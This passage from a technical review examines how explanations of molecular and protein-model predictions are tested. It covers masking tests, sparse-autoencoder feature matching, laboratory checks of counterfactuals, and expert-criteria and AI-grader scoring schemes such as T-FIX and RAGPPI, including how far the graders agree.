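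Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, measured how much information still reaches the model after masking. They took pairs of molecules that shared a substructure but had very different predicted solubilities, and masked everything the two did not share. If the masking worked perfectly, the model would give both molecules the same prediction. For pairs in which the unshared piece was attached at one point, setting its features to zero reduced the average difference between predictions from 2.81 to 2.08, so nearly three quarters of the difference remained.

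Their alternative replaces the masked piece with other pieces that could plausibly occur there and averages the predictions. When they used a tool called CReM to take replacements from known compounds, the difference fell to 1.68, which is still 60% of the original. CReM found valid replacements for only 88% of these pairs, and for only 53% when the unshared piece was attached at several points, so the comparison leaves out some of the harder cases.

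How atoms are masked can change which explanation method looks best. Janisiów and colleagues masked the 10% of atoms that, according to an explanation, raised a prediction most, or the 10% that lowered it most. They then counted how often the prediction moved in the expected direction, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The table shows the results for models that predict whether a molecule inhibits CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down many drugs.

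| Explanation method | Features set to zero | Replaced with pieces of known compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 72% |
| Saliency | 63% | 53% |
| GNNExplainer | 58% | 59% |
| Random atoms | 50% | 50% |

Integrated gradients came first when the features were set to zero and third when the atoms were replaced. Results varied widely between models, so the smaller gaps mean little, but a fall from 84% to 56% is unlikely to be noise. A likely reason is that integrated gradients usually measures influence relative to an input whose features are all zero, so setting features to zero tests the method on the same artificial comparison it used to produce the highlights. The right-hand column is probably more relevant to a chemist who will replace a group with another real group.

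Realistic replacement adds its own assumptions. With a second tool, DiffLinker, which generates replacement pieces atom by atom, no explanation method scored above 59% on any of the five properties tested. Janisiów and colleagues also discarded a replacement if the explanation method rated it as more influential than the original atoms. This is sensible, since replacing an influential group with a more influential one tests nothing, but it makes the evidence depend partly on the method being tested.

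Matuszek and colleagues' networks avoid the difficulty because a blank atom in them can neither send nor receive messages, so setting an atom's features to zero has exactly the same effect as removing it. Developers of ordinary models could aim for the same property, or include partly masked molecules in the training data so that the test is not the first time the model processes them.

### Matching a model's features to a protein database

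Some explanations describe what a model has learned, rather than why it made one prediction. A protein language model learns from millions of protein sequences by filling in hidden amino acids, much as a text model learns by filling in missing words. Researchers want to know whether such a model has learned concepts that a biochemist would recognise, such as a binding site.

Looking at single neurons, the model's basic units, doesn't help much because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at any one time. Their protein model, a small version of ESM-2, has 320 neurons in each of its six layers, and they turned each layer into 10,240 features. If $x$ is the activity of the 320 neurons at one amino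 acid, the autoencoder learns to rebuild it as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is, $d_i$ is the pattern of neuron activity that the feature stands for, and $b$ is a constant.

To find out what the features represent, Simon and Zou compared them with Swiss-Prot, a database of protein entries reviewed by curators. They used 50,000 proteins and 433 concepts, including binding sites, structural patterns and domains (sections of a protein with their own structure or function). For each feature and concept, they tested how well the feature's activity identified the amino acids labeled with that concept.

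#### How the score works

Standard scoring would have penalised precise features. One feature responds to just two positions in the domain that defines tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It found both positions in all 45 of these enzymes in the test set and was never active in the wrong place. But the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature marked only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids. Simon and Zou therefore counted correct hits by amino acid and coverage by domain:

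$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active amino acids that have the label}}{\text{all active amino acids}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one hit}}{\text{all domains with the label}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The recombinase feature has an F1 of 1 with recall by domain, but would have an F1 of about 0.02 with ordinary recall. Measuring recall by domain is reasonable, though a perfect score then doesn't show that a feature represents the whole domain. This one might detect only the two conserved positions.

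Simon and Zou counted a feature as matching a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 both in the half of the proteins used to find the match and in the half held back to check it. Up to 2,548 features in a layer passed, compared with at most 46 neurons. Much of that gap arises because the autoencoder has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. The shares that passed were about 25% of features and 14% of neurons. The range of concepts is better evidence that the autoencoder helped, since the features matched up to 143 different concepts and the neurons only 15.

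They also ran a control that studies with people often lack. They shuffled the protein model's learned numbers, trained new autoencoders on the result and repeated the matching. Hundreds of features still matched individual types of amino acid, which are present in the input, but none matched a biological concept. The original matches therefore reflect something the model had learned. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) uses a different control, which checks how well position in the sequence alone predicts a feature. Signal peptides, for example, usually sit at the start of a protein, so a feature that responds only to the first 20 positions could seem to detect them.

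#### When a discovery counts as an error

A database can confirm only what its curators have recorded. One of Simon and Zou's features responds to a single position in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. It was strongly active in one protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, which counted as a false positive. Another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in that protein, so Swiss-Prot had probably omitted a correct label. Simon and Zou found a similar gap for a domain in a family of protein-cutting enzymes. Another feature pointed to possible binding sites that no database had recorded, and only an experiment could show whether they exist.

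Missing labels can greatly lower a feature's F1 score. Suppose a feature correctly marks one amino acid in each of 100 proteins, but curators have labelled the motif in only 30 of them. Its precision would be 0.30, its recall 1 and its F1 0.46, which is below the cut-off. A feature that detected a motif unknown to science would score zero. In the sets that Simon and Zou examined, Swiss-Prot concepts accounted for less than 20% of features across the layers. The score can't distinguish new biology from noise among the rest.

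The gaps are large outside well-studied proteins. *Evaluating the advancements in protein language models for encoding strategies* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiments had established the function of less than 0.3% of the more than 240 million sequences in UniProt, which includes Swiss-Prot. Swiss-Prot is far better annotated, but its proteins are the ones biologists already understand best, so agreement with it may overstate how well a feature's meaning holds for other proteins.

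Simon and Zou tried to explain the unlabelled features with a language model. They showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, then had it describe the feature and use that description to predict the feature's activity in other proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. This method resembles forward simulation with a language model in place of a participant. It can work without a label for the feature, but Claude also received the proteins' database entries, so it still relied partly on what biologists had recorded.

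#### A match does not show that the model uses the feature

A feature can track binding sites without influencing the model's output. Simon and Zou tested for influence by artificially raising a feature and observing what the model did. Collagen has a glycine at every third position, and some features respond to this pattern. When Simon and Zou raised these features at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Features that merely detect glycine affected only the position where they were raised. This is good evidence that the model uses the features that respond to the pattern, but Simon and Zou chose this case because it was easy to measure, and it doesn't show that most of the 2,548 matches would pass a similar test.

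Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, also point out that one feature often mixes several concepts, so a high F1 with one concept may hide the others. They use the annotations during training so that certain features correspond to chosen concepts from the start. This produces cleaner features, but their agreement with the annotations is then partly built in, so it is weaker evidence about what the protein model had learned by itself.

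### Testing the claim in a laboratory

An experiment can test an explanation's claim about nature even where expert opinion would be little help.

Some molecules clump together in water, which is a persistent problem in drug screening. The clumps disrupt proteins indiscriminately, so the molecule looks like a promising inhibitor when it isn't. Chemists have not agreed on what causes clumping, and small changes to a molecule can have surprising effects. *Mitigating Molecular Aggregation in Drug Discovery With Predictive Insights From Explainable AI* (Sturm, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two molecules that differ by a single methyl group. The one with the methyl group clumps and the other doesn't, which the paper describes as not chemically intuitive. If a panel of chemists were asked whether an explanation of this difference was convincing, they would have little basis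 for judging it.

Sturm and colleagues trained a model called MEGAN to predict clumping. They used it to highlight atoms and to produce counterfactuals, which are molecules changed as little as possible to reverse the prediction. One counterfactual for clioquinol, a drug known to clump, was methylclioquinol, in which a methyl group replaces the hydrogen on clioquinol's oxygen. Nobody had tested whether methylclioquinol clumps. Sturm and colleagues made it and used scattered light to measure particle size in solutions of both molecules, at ten concentrations from 0.5 to 100 micromolar. Clioquinol formed larger particles as the concentration rose, but methylclioquinol did not.

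The experiment shows that this small change prevents clumping under these conditions, but it is weak evidence that the model is reliable in general. On 58 other drugs, MEGAN recognised 24 of the 28 that don't clump but only 15 of the 30 that do. It was therefore right in 24 of its 39 "doesn't clump" predictions (62%), so one more such correct prediction is not remarkable.

The experiment also doesn't establish the reason. The new methyl group removes a hydrogen bond that clioquinol could form, and it adds bulk that may keep the flat molecules from stacking. Sturm and colleagues mention both effects and suggest that the model responds to them. A laboratory could separate the chemical effects by testing a molecule that loses the hydrogen bond without gaining bulk. Sturm and colleagues would have to run the model on such molecules and compare its outputs to find out which effect it responds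 to.

Anyone can test one claim in a counterfactual without a laboratory, by running the model on both molecules to confirm that adding the methyl group reverses the prediction. This claim is faithful to the model even if the light-scattering experiment doesn't bear out the prediction. Neither the run nor the experiment tests the highlighted atoms or the interpretation in terms of hydrogen bonds.

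#### A new class of antibiotics

The best-known laboratory success for explanations in this field is the discovery of a class of antibiotics. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Wong, Zheng and colleagues looked for the parts of molecules responsible for a model's high scores, and used them to choose classes of compounds to test. One class was active against Gram-positive bacteria, including drug-resistant MRSA. Wong told MIT News there is strong evidence that the compounds work by collapsing the gradient across the bacterial membrane. Bacteria need this gradient to produce ATP, their energy supply. The compounds do little damage to human cell membranes.

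The researchers had to learn that mechanism from experiments on bacteria, because a highlighted substructure can't show what a molecule does to a membrane. They used the explanation to choose which compounds to try, and the results strongly support its usefulness. The results support its faithfulness less directly, because compounds that share a substructure usually have other features in common, such as size or oiliness. The model may have given the compounds high scores for those features instead, and they would still have killed the bacteria.

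#### Contact residues in a published structure

Measured structures can sometimes replace a new experiment. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro*, released in 2026, predicts what a protein does and writes out its reasoning. Its developers checked one prediction against a published structure and examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes at each step. The attention was concentrated on the residues that touch the partner molecule in the structure.

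In another example, a protein contained a domain that normally acts as an enzyme, but three residues in its active site had changed and now formed a surface where another protein binds. BioReason-Pro correctly described the protein as a scaffold, which holds other proteins in place, and its attention fell on those three residues. Three residues picked at random from a protein of 300 would be exactly these about once in 4.5 million attempts, so random selection is not a serious explanation. But the model may attend to the active site in every protein of this family, including the working enzymes, so its attention here should be compared with its attention in those enzymes.

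Arc Institute concludes from the contact residues that BioReason-Pro attended to the right evidence. But attention on a residue doesn't show that the residue decided the answer, and it shows even less about the written reasoning. The model learned to write its reasoning from 130,000 examples, which GPT-5 generated from lists of each protein's domains and known interactions. The developers could run a simple perturbation test, changing the three residues back to their usual forms to see whether the model then calls the protein an enzyme and whether the written reasoning changes with the answer.

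Two successful examples also can't show how often the attention is in the right place. The developers report that the model has trouble with proteins that have no clear domains, gives mixed results for sequences of about 100 amino acids and does poorly on shorter ones. Checking the attention on a random sample that included such proteins would be more informative than two chosen cases. Using existing structures would keep the check cheap, whereas new experiments can cost over a thousand dollars per protein.

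### Many criteria for one explanation

Anyone who repeats a computed test on the same model and data should get the same score, apart from some randomness in the method. This is an advantage over a panel of experts, but researchers still have to choose which test to run. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that introduce or use computed scores for explanations and sorts the scores into 41 groups. The groups serve seven aims, including fidelity (roughly, faithfulness), parsimony, plausibility and consistency. An explanation that highlights one atom is more parsimonious than one that highlights ten, but highlighting fewer atoms may also make it less faithful.

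Dembinsky and colleagues also compared their scheme with earlier reviews and found no agreed list of aims. One earlier framework lists twelve aims, while another review considers only faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Developers can therefore pick from dozens of respectable scores after seeing the results, unless they preregister their choice. None of these scores alone shows whether an explanation will help a chemist.

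Two of the protein studies show that explanations can do well on one test and poorly on another. In *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning*, the explanations did poorly when the highlighted connections were removed but agreed very well with known biology, such as the residues that carry out an enzyme's reaction. The paper argues that agreement with biology is the more meaningful test for explanations of protein function. Yao, Song and colleagues' allergen explanations did the opposite, identifying residues that mattered to the model but missing the epitopes. If agreement with biology were the only test, those explanations would have failed, and researchers would not have learned that an accurate allergen classifier was ignoring epitopes.

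Running both tests is more informative than choosing between them, because each combination of results suggests something different:

| Does removing the highlighted residues change the prediction? | Do they match a measured site? | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the site, and the explanation describes this correctly |
| Yes | No | The model uses another cue, or the site is missing from the database |
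| No | Yes | The model has other evidence for the same answer, or the explanation finds the site without reflecting the model |
| No | No | Nothing supports the explanation |

Where a row allows two readings, researchers can often tell them apart with another calculation. If removing the residues has no effect but they match a measured site, researchers can remove several groups of residues together, which should change the prediction if the model has redundant evidence for it. They can also shuffle the model's learned numbers, as Simon and Zou did, and run the explanation method again. If the method still highlights the site, it can find the site without using what the model learned.

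## Recording expert judgement once and reusing it

Software can check whether a molecule contains an amide, but most claims in a written rationale are harder to test by calculation. No database lists what a good rationale for a particular kinase inhibitor would contain. Specialists could read every rationale, but they would have to do so again each time the model changed. Some researchers have therefore used experts to build a measuring tool, then had software do the measuring.

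### How T-FIX scores an explanation

Havaldar and colleagues built T-FIX around expert criteria, which are written statements of what experts consider relevant to a task. One of the tasks is predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and one criterion for it is that age over 65 makes rapid progression more likely. A language model, GPT-5-mini, compares each explanation with the criteria:

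1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges any that repeat each other, so that repetition earns nothing.
2. It sets aside claims that the input data don't support or that don't help explain the prediction. About 77% of claims pass.
3. For each criterion, it gathers the remaining claims that bear on it. A claim can belong to several groups.
4. It labels each group as a complete match with the criterion (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0).

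Each claim then takes the highest score of any group it belongs to, and the explanation's score is the average over all its claims. If $n$ is the number of claims, $K_i$ the set of criteria whose groups contain claim $i$, and $s_k$ the score of the group for criterion $k$, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{k \in K_i} s_k$$

A claim that belongs to no group counts as 0, and so does one that the model set aside in step 2.

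Suppose a hospital record shows a 70-year-old with a temperature of 39 °C, a heart rate of 110 and a history of migraine. A model predicts sepsis and gives five reasons. One criterion, SIRS, requires at least two warning signs from a fixed list that includes fever and a fast heart rate.

| Claim | How it fares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature is 39 °C | Meets the SIRS criterion together with the heart rate | 1 |
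| The heart rate is 110 | Complete for SIRS and partial for a criterion about blood pressure, so it takes the higher score | 1 |
| The patient is elderly | Partial, because the criterion specifies an age over 65 | 0.5 |
| The patient has a history of migraine | In the record, but matches no criterion | 0 |
| The patient looks distressed | Not in the record | 0 |

The explanation scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.5.

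Experts improved this procedure while Havaldar and colleagues were developing it. The original version scored each claim separately, until the experts pointed out that a criterion such as SIRS depends on several facts together. That version also used a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but nobody could say what separated a 0.4 from a 0.6, and the language model's scores changed from one run to the next.

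Scoring is cheap once the criteria exist. Havaldar and colleagues spent about $1,500 to generate and score roughly 17,000 explanations, or about nine cents each. By comparison, Narayanan and colleagues paid their chemists $10 for each reasoning trace.

#### What a high score leaves open

If the model in the example had stopped after its first two claims, it would have scored 1. The score measures how much of an explanation is relevant and doesn't penalise omissions, so a developer who optimised for it could end up with short, safe explanations. Havaldar and colleagues also measure the range of criteria the explanations draw on, but only across a whole dataset.

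A high score also doesn't mean that the prediction is right. When GPT-5.2-Pro classified astronomical objects by their changing brightness, it was right 24% of the time, yet its explanations scored 0.85 on average. Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent association between accuracy and score in any field, and reasonably conclude that the score measures a separate quality. A high-scoring explanation is therefore not a reason for a chemist to trust the prediction. The scoring doesn't test faithfulness either, because the grader never examines the model that made the prediction.

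### Who wrote the criteria and who checked the scores

Of the seven T-FIX tasks, two are in cosmology, two in psychology and three in medicine, and none is in biochemistry. In Havaldar and colleagues' instructions for adding a new field, an AI system drafts the criteria and expert review is optional. A laboratory that skipped the review would measure how well explanations agree with an AI's reading of the literature.

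Even the ten experts who worked on T-FIX started from a draft, a list of criteria that OpenAI's o3 model proposed after searching the literature. The experts could delete, correct or add criteria, and they left about 90% of the list unchanged. The draft may have been good, but the experts may also have overlooked gaps, because approving a sensible item is easier than noticing that one is missing. A second group of experts could write a list without seeing the draft, and comparing the two lists would show how much the draft had influenced the first group. Some errors remained until a later check, when the heart specialists noticed a definition that treated 30 as "advanced age".

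To validate the pipeline, six people checked its work on 35 explanations, giving half credit for minor errors. They rated it 94% accurate at splitting explanations into claims, 87% at filtering and grouping the claims, and 92% at assigning the final labels. Agreement between the annotators (kappa) was 0.72 for the splitting and about 0.40 for the other two steps. The lower values are partly to be expected when almost all the verdicts are favourable.

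A bigger weakness is that the annotators were doctoral students in machine learning who were also authors of the paper. The experts had trained them, and any careful person can check whether a sentence has been split correctly. But a surgeon should judge whether claims about a photograph fully capture a rule of safe gallbladder surgery.

The experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples for each task. Havaldar and colleagues report that the experts largely agreed with the labels, but don't give a rate of agreement. In one case, the grader gave full marks to the claim that fading at all wavelengths supports a particular type of supernova, and the astrophysicists objected that many short-lived objects fade in this way. In biochemistry, a grader could make the same mistake by giving full marks for a kinase inhibitor's hinge-binding ring, which many such drugs share.

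### RAGPPI and protein interactions

*RAGPPI* (Jeon, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a subject much closer to biochemistry. It is a set of questions about what happens when two proteins interact, which drug researchers need to know when they choose a target. Eighteen drug-discovery researchers helped build it. Five described in interviews what information they look for, three judged ten trial answers, and ten judged the 500 answers in the main set. GPT-4o had written each answer from a paper's abstract.

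The ten experts labelled 383 answers perfect, 71 acceptable and 46 incorrect. They also revised 482 of the 500 by more than a clause, including at least 365 that they had labelled perfect. The revised answers therefore record much more of their expertise than the labels do.

Each expert judged a different 50 answers, so nobody knows how often two of them would have agreed. In the trial, kappa among the three experts was 0.52 for the three labels and 0.86 for perfect answers versus all others. But the final dataset also counts acceptable answers as correct, so the 0.86 doesn't apply to it.

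#### The automatic evaluator

Jeon and colleagues then built an evaluator to reproduce the experts' labels. It breaks the answer and the abstract into single facts and measures how similar each fact in the answer is to the closest fact in the abstract. Three versions of GPT-4o vote on the label. The first uses the average similarity, which was typically 0.83 for correct answers and 0.72 for incorrect ones. The second counts the facts that resemble nothing in the abstract, and the third compares the whole answer with the expert's revised version.

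They tested it on 35 correct and 35 incorrect answers, alongside GPT-4o working without these aids:

| Evaluator | Correct answers rejected | Incorrect answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o by itself | 31% | 74% |
| GPT-4o with the abstract | 6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o with the abstract and the expert's answer | 0% | 83% |
| Full evaluator | 3% | 6% |

The full evaluator disagreed with the experts on only three of the 70 answers. This probably overstates its accuracy a little, because Jeon and colleagues excluded the examples used in its prompts from the test but calculated the typical similarity values from all the labelled answers, including those in the test. The evaluator also misjudged two of only 35 incorrect answers, which is compatible with a true error rate as high as 19% on such answers.

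Expert labels cost $100 for 50 answers, or $2 each. Jeon and colleagues had the evaluator's first two voters label another 5,000 answers, which would have cost $10,000 at that rate, and kept the 3,720 (74%) that both accepted. The experts had accepted 91% of the earlier answers. If the new answers were about as good, the evaluator rejected at least 18% of the correct ones. Losing correct answers does no harm when answers are plentiful, but it would be a serious fault in a tool for scoring one model's explanations.

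The evaluator also tests whether an answer agrees with an abstract, which is narrower than testing whether it is scientifically correct. Similarity is a crude measure even of agreement. "Activates" and "inhibits" appear in similar sentences, so an answer that reverses the mechanism might still be rated as similar to the abstract.

### A protein model with 16,384 descriptions

Some sets of explanations are too large for experts to read in full. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a protein language model far larger than the one in Simon and Zou's InterPLM. The sparse autoencoder they used has 16,384 features, and GPT-5 wrote a description of each one. They used the features to predict what kind of reaction an enzyme carries out, and offered the descriptions as the reasons for each prediction.

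If three experts each spent five minutes on every description, the total would be

$$\frac{16{,}384 \times 5 \times 3}{60} \approx 4{,}100 \text{ hours}$$

or about 34 working weeks for each expert. Hu and colleagues point out that the features most informative about each class of enzyme have descriptions that fit textbook biochemistry. For example, the top feature for enzymes that transfer electrons describes a site that binds NAD(P)H, a molecule that carries electrons. This is encouraging, but it covers a handful of features chosen because they were informative.

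A random sample would be better evidence. Three experts could check 400 descriptions in 100 hours and estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share of all the descriptions are accurate. They still wouldn't know which of the other 15,984 were wrong. An AI grader could look for those, and researchers could test the grader against the experts' 400 verdicts.

### How closely AI graders match experts

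In a materials science study, an AI grader's scores were fairly close to those of experts. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents tried to reproduce published computational results, and a separate AI grader scored each attempt from 1 to 5. Experts scored 40 of the attempts without seeing the grader's scores. The weighted kappa between grader and experts, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones, was 0.69, and 80% of the grader's scores were within one point of the experts' scores.

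Huang and colleagues consider this level of agreement close enough for analysing results in bulk, which seems right, but it is less reassuring for a single attempt. The scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale in eight of the 40 cases, and even one point can matter because a 4 counts as a success and a 3 doesn't. The grader also judged attempts to reproduce a result, not explanations.

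AI models did much worse in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether they can judge research proposals in AI safety. Ten researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher strongly preferred one proposal, and the AI model has to say which. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match it 77% of the time. None of the other models they tested did clearly better than guessing.

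Two of the models' faults would also affect how they grade explanations. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A grader with this fault might favour a rationale that keeps repeating "inhibits the enzyme" over one that gives a better mechanism.

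The two studies differ in subject, models and method, so no single difference explains the gap in their results, but one likely reason is how much work the experts had already done. Huang and colleagues' grader could compare each attempt with a procedure that experts had written for that particular result. In TASTE, the models had only a general scoring guide, and the researchers themselves found the task difficult, agreeing with each other only 53% of the time before discussion.

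Showing a model past verdicts cannot replace giving it written criteria. When Baig and colleagues added examples of the researchers' preferences, some models improved and others didn't. The models' stated reasons suggested that they often used shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

### Simulated users

If an explanation is supposed to help people do a task, researchers can simulate the person doing the task instead of the expert who would rate the explanation. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced this check, in which a trained model takes the place of human participants. Chen and Talwalkar later described it for the fraud data.

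To find out whether coloured atoms help chemists predict what a model will do when they remove a group from a molecule, a researcher would train two simulated users, one on molecules with the colours and one on the same molecules without them. If both did equally well on new molecules, the colours probably contain little that is useful for this task.

Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks, including one in which people had to decide whether a model's training data contained a fault. When one explanation helped the simulated users much more than another, it also helped people more. Smaller differences between explanations in simulation may not hold for people.

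A simulated user differs from a chemist in ways that could make an explanation seem more or less useful than it is. Unlike Baer and colleagues' participants, it never becomes overconfident. It can use patterns that no person would notice, such as differences in the third decimal place of an atom's score. But it starts with no knowledge of chemistry, so it may fail to learn from a hint that any chemist would understand.

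#### Language models as readers

More recent versions use a language model, which already knows some biology and needs no training for the task. Researchers mostly use them to test descriptions of a model's features, as Simon and Zou did with Claude. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the main variants for text. The language model predicts either how strongly each word activates the feature or only whether a passage or a highlighted word activates it. The yes-or-no questions take less compute and are also easier to put to people.

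Paulo and Belrose object that a low score could result from either a poor description or a feature with no clear meaning. They propose a test without descriptions, in which the evaluator sees five passages, four of which activate the feature, and picks the one that doesn't. Across 56 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.85.

Paulo and Belrose hold that AI evaluators are valid only if their judgements correlate strongly with people's. They served as the human evaluators themselves, and they were reading ordinary text. Few biochemists could find the odd one out among five amino acid sequences just by looking, so for proteins there may be no human performance to compare the AI's with.

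### Expert bias in the criteria

Expert criteria describe what a field already believes. Some kinase inhibitors, for example, bind outside the ATP pocket. If specialists in the ATP pocket wrote the criteria, an explanation that correctly named another site would match no criterion and score 0. A live panel might reject it too, but one of its members could also look it up. With written criteria, the same mistake would recur for every such explanation until somebody changed the criteria.

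Anyone can read a list of criteria and object to it, which is impossible with a bare score of 3 out of 5. T-FIX lets users swap criteria, so two groups of specialists who disagree can each supply a list. Scoring the same explanations with both lists will show whether the disagreement changes which model scores best.

Criteria also go out of date. Jeon and colleagues plan to revise RAGPPI when a widely used database of protein interactions changes, and to number each version. Scores from different versions would not be strictly comparable, so developers would have to rescore older models.

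### Errors that the grader shares with the explainer

GPT-4o wrote the answers in RAGPPI, and when it graded them using only the abstracts, it accepted all 35 incorrect ones. It had already misread those abstracts when writing the answers, so its grading was not an independent check. Jeon and colleagues' full evaluator also runs on GPT-4o but does far better, which suggests that a model can catch some of its own errors if it has to compare facts one at a time.

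Descriptions of protein features could have a subtler version of this problem. Suppose GPT-5 gives a motif the wrong name and, when it later reads that name, looks for the same motif. Its predictions of the feature's activity would be accurate and the description would score well, but a biochemist who read it would look for something else.

Using a grader from another company should help, though perhaps less than hoped. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the four larger language models, from four different developers, correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.91 and with a person at 0.77 to 0.84. The models may share habits of judgement that people don't, but the correlations with the person would be lower anyway, because the person saw far fewer examples of each feature, which makes the human scores noisier.

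T-FIX may contain a case of a grader favouring its own model family. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of six models on two of the three tasks compared when a Gemini model was the grader, but fourth on both when GPT-5-mini was the grader. The gaps between models were small on one of the tasks, so this result is a reason to check for favouritism but doesn't prove it.

### Replacing the grader

That comparison was part of a test in which Havaldar and colleagues replaced the grader and kept everything else the same. On the gallbladder surgery task, the three graders produced these scores, with each model's rank in brackets:

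| Model that wrote the explanations | Graded by GPT-5-mini | Graded by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Graded by Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 0.54 (6) | 0.68 (2) | 0.69 (1) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 (1) | 0.78 (1) | 0.64 (3) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 (2) | 0.67 (4) | 0.67 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 (3) | 0.67 (3) | 0.62 (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69 (4) | 0.66 (5) | 0.59 (5=) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 (5) | 0.63 (6) | 0.59 (5=) |

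Havaldar and colleagues conclude that the rankings are largely consistent. That is fair for five of the six models, but GPT-5.2-Pro ranks last with one grader and first with another. A hospital choosing between these models would decide differently depending on the grader.

The scores also depend on the grader. On a cosmology task, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.77 when graded by GPT-5-mini and 0.47 when graded by Qwen. A developer who changed graders between two versions of a model could easily mistake the resulting change in score for progress or decline.

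Qwen is a small model and may just be a worse grader. Havaldar and colleagues had also adjusted the prompts to suit GPT-5-mini. For instance, when it put too few claims into groups, they added examples with larger groups. The prompts may therefore have worked less well for the other two models.

Companies regularly withdraw old models, so a laboratory that relies on a commercial grader will eventually have to replace it. An open model that the laboratory runs itself can stay unchanged for as long as needed, but it will gradually fall behind newer ones. In either case, the laboratory should keep a set of explanations scored by its experts and test every new grader on them before using it. Forty items, the number in Huang and colleagues' check, would be enough to expose a bad grader but not to distinguish a good one from a slightly worse one.
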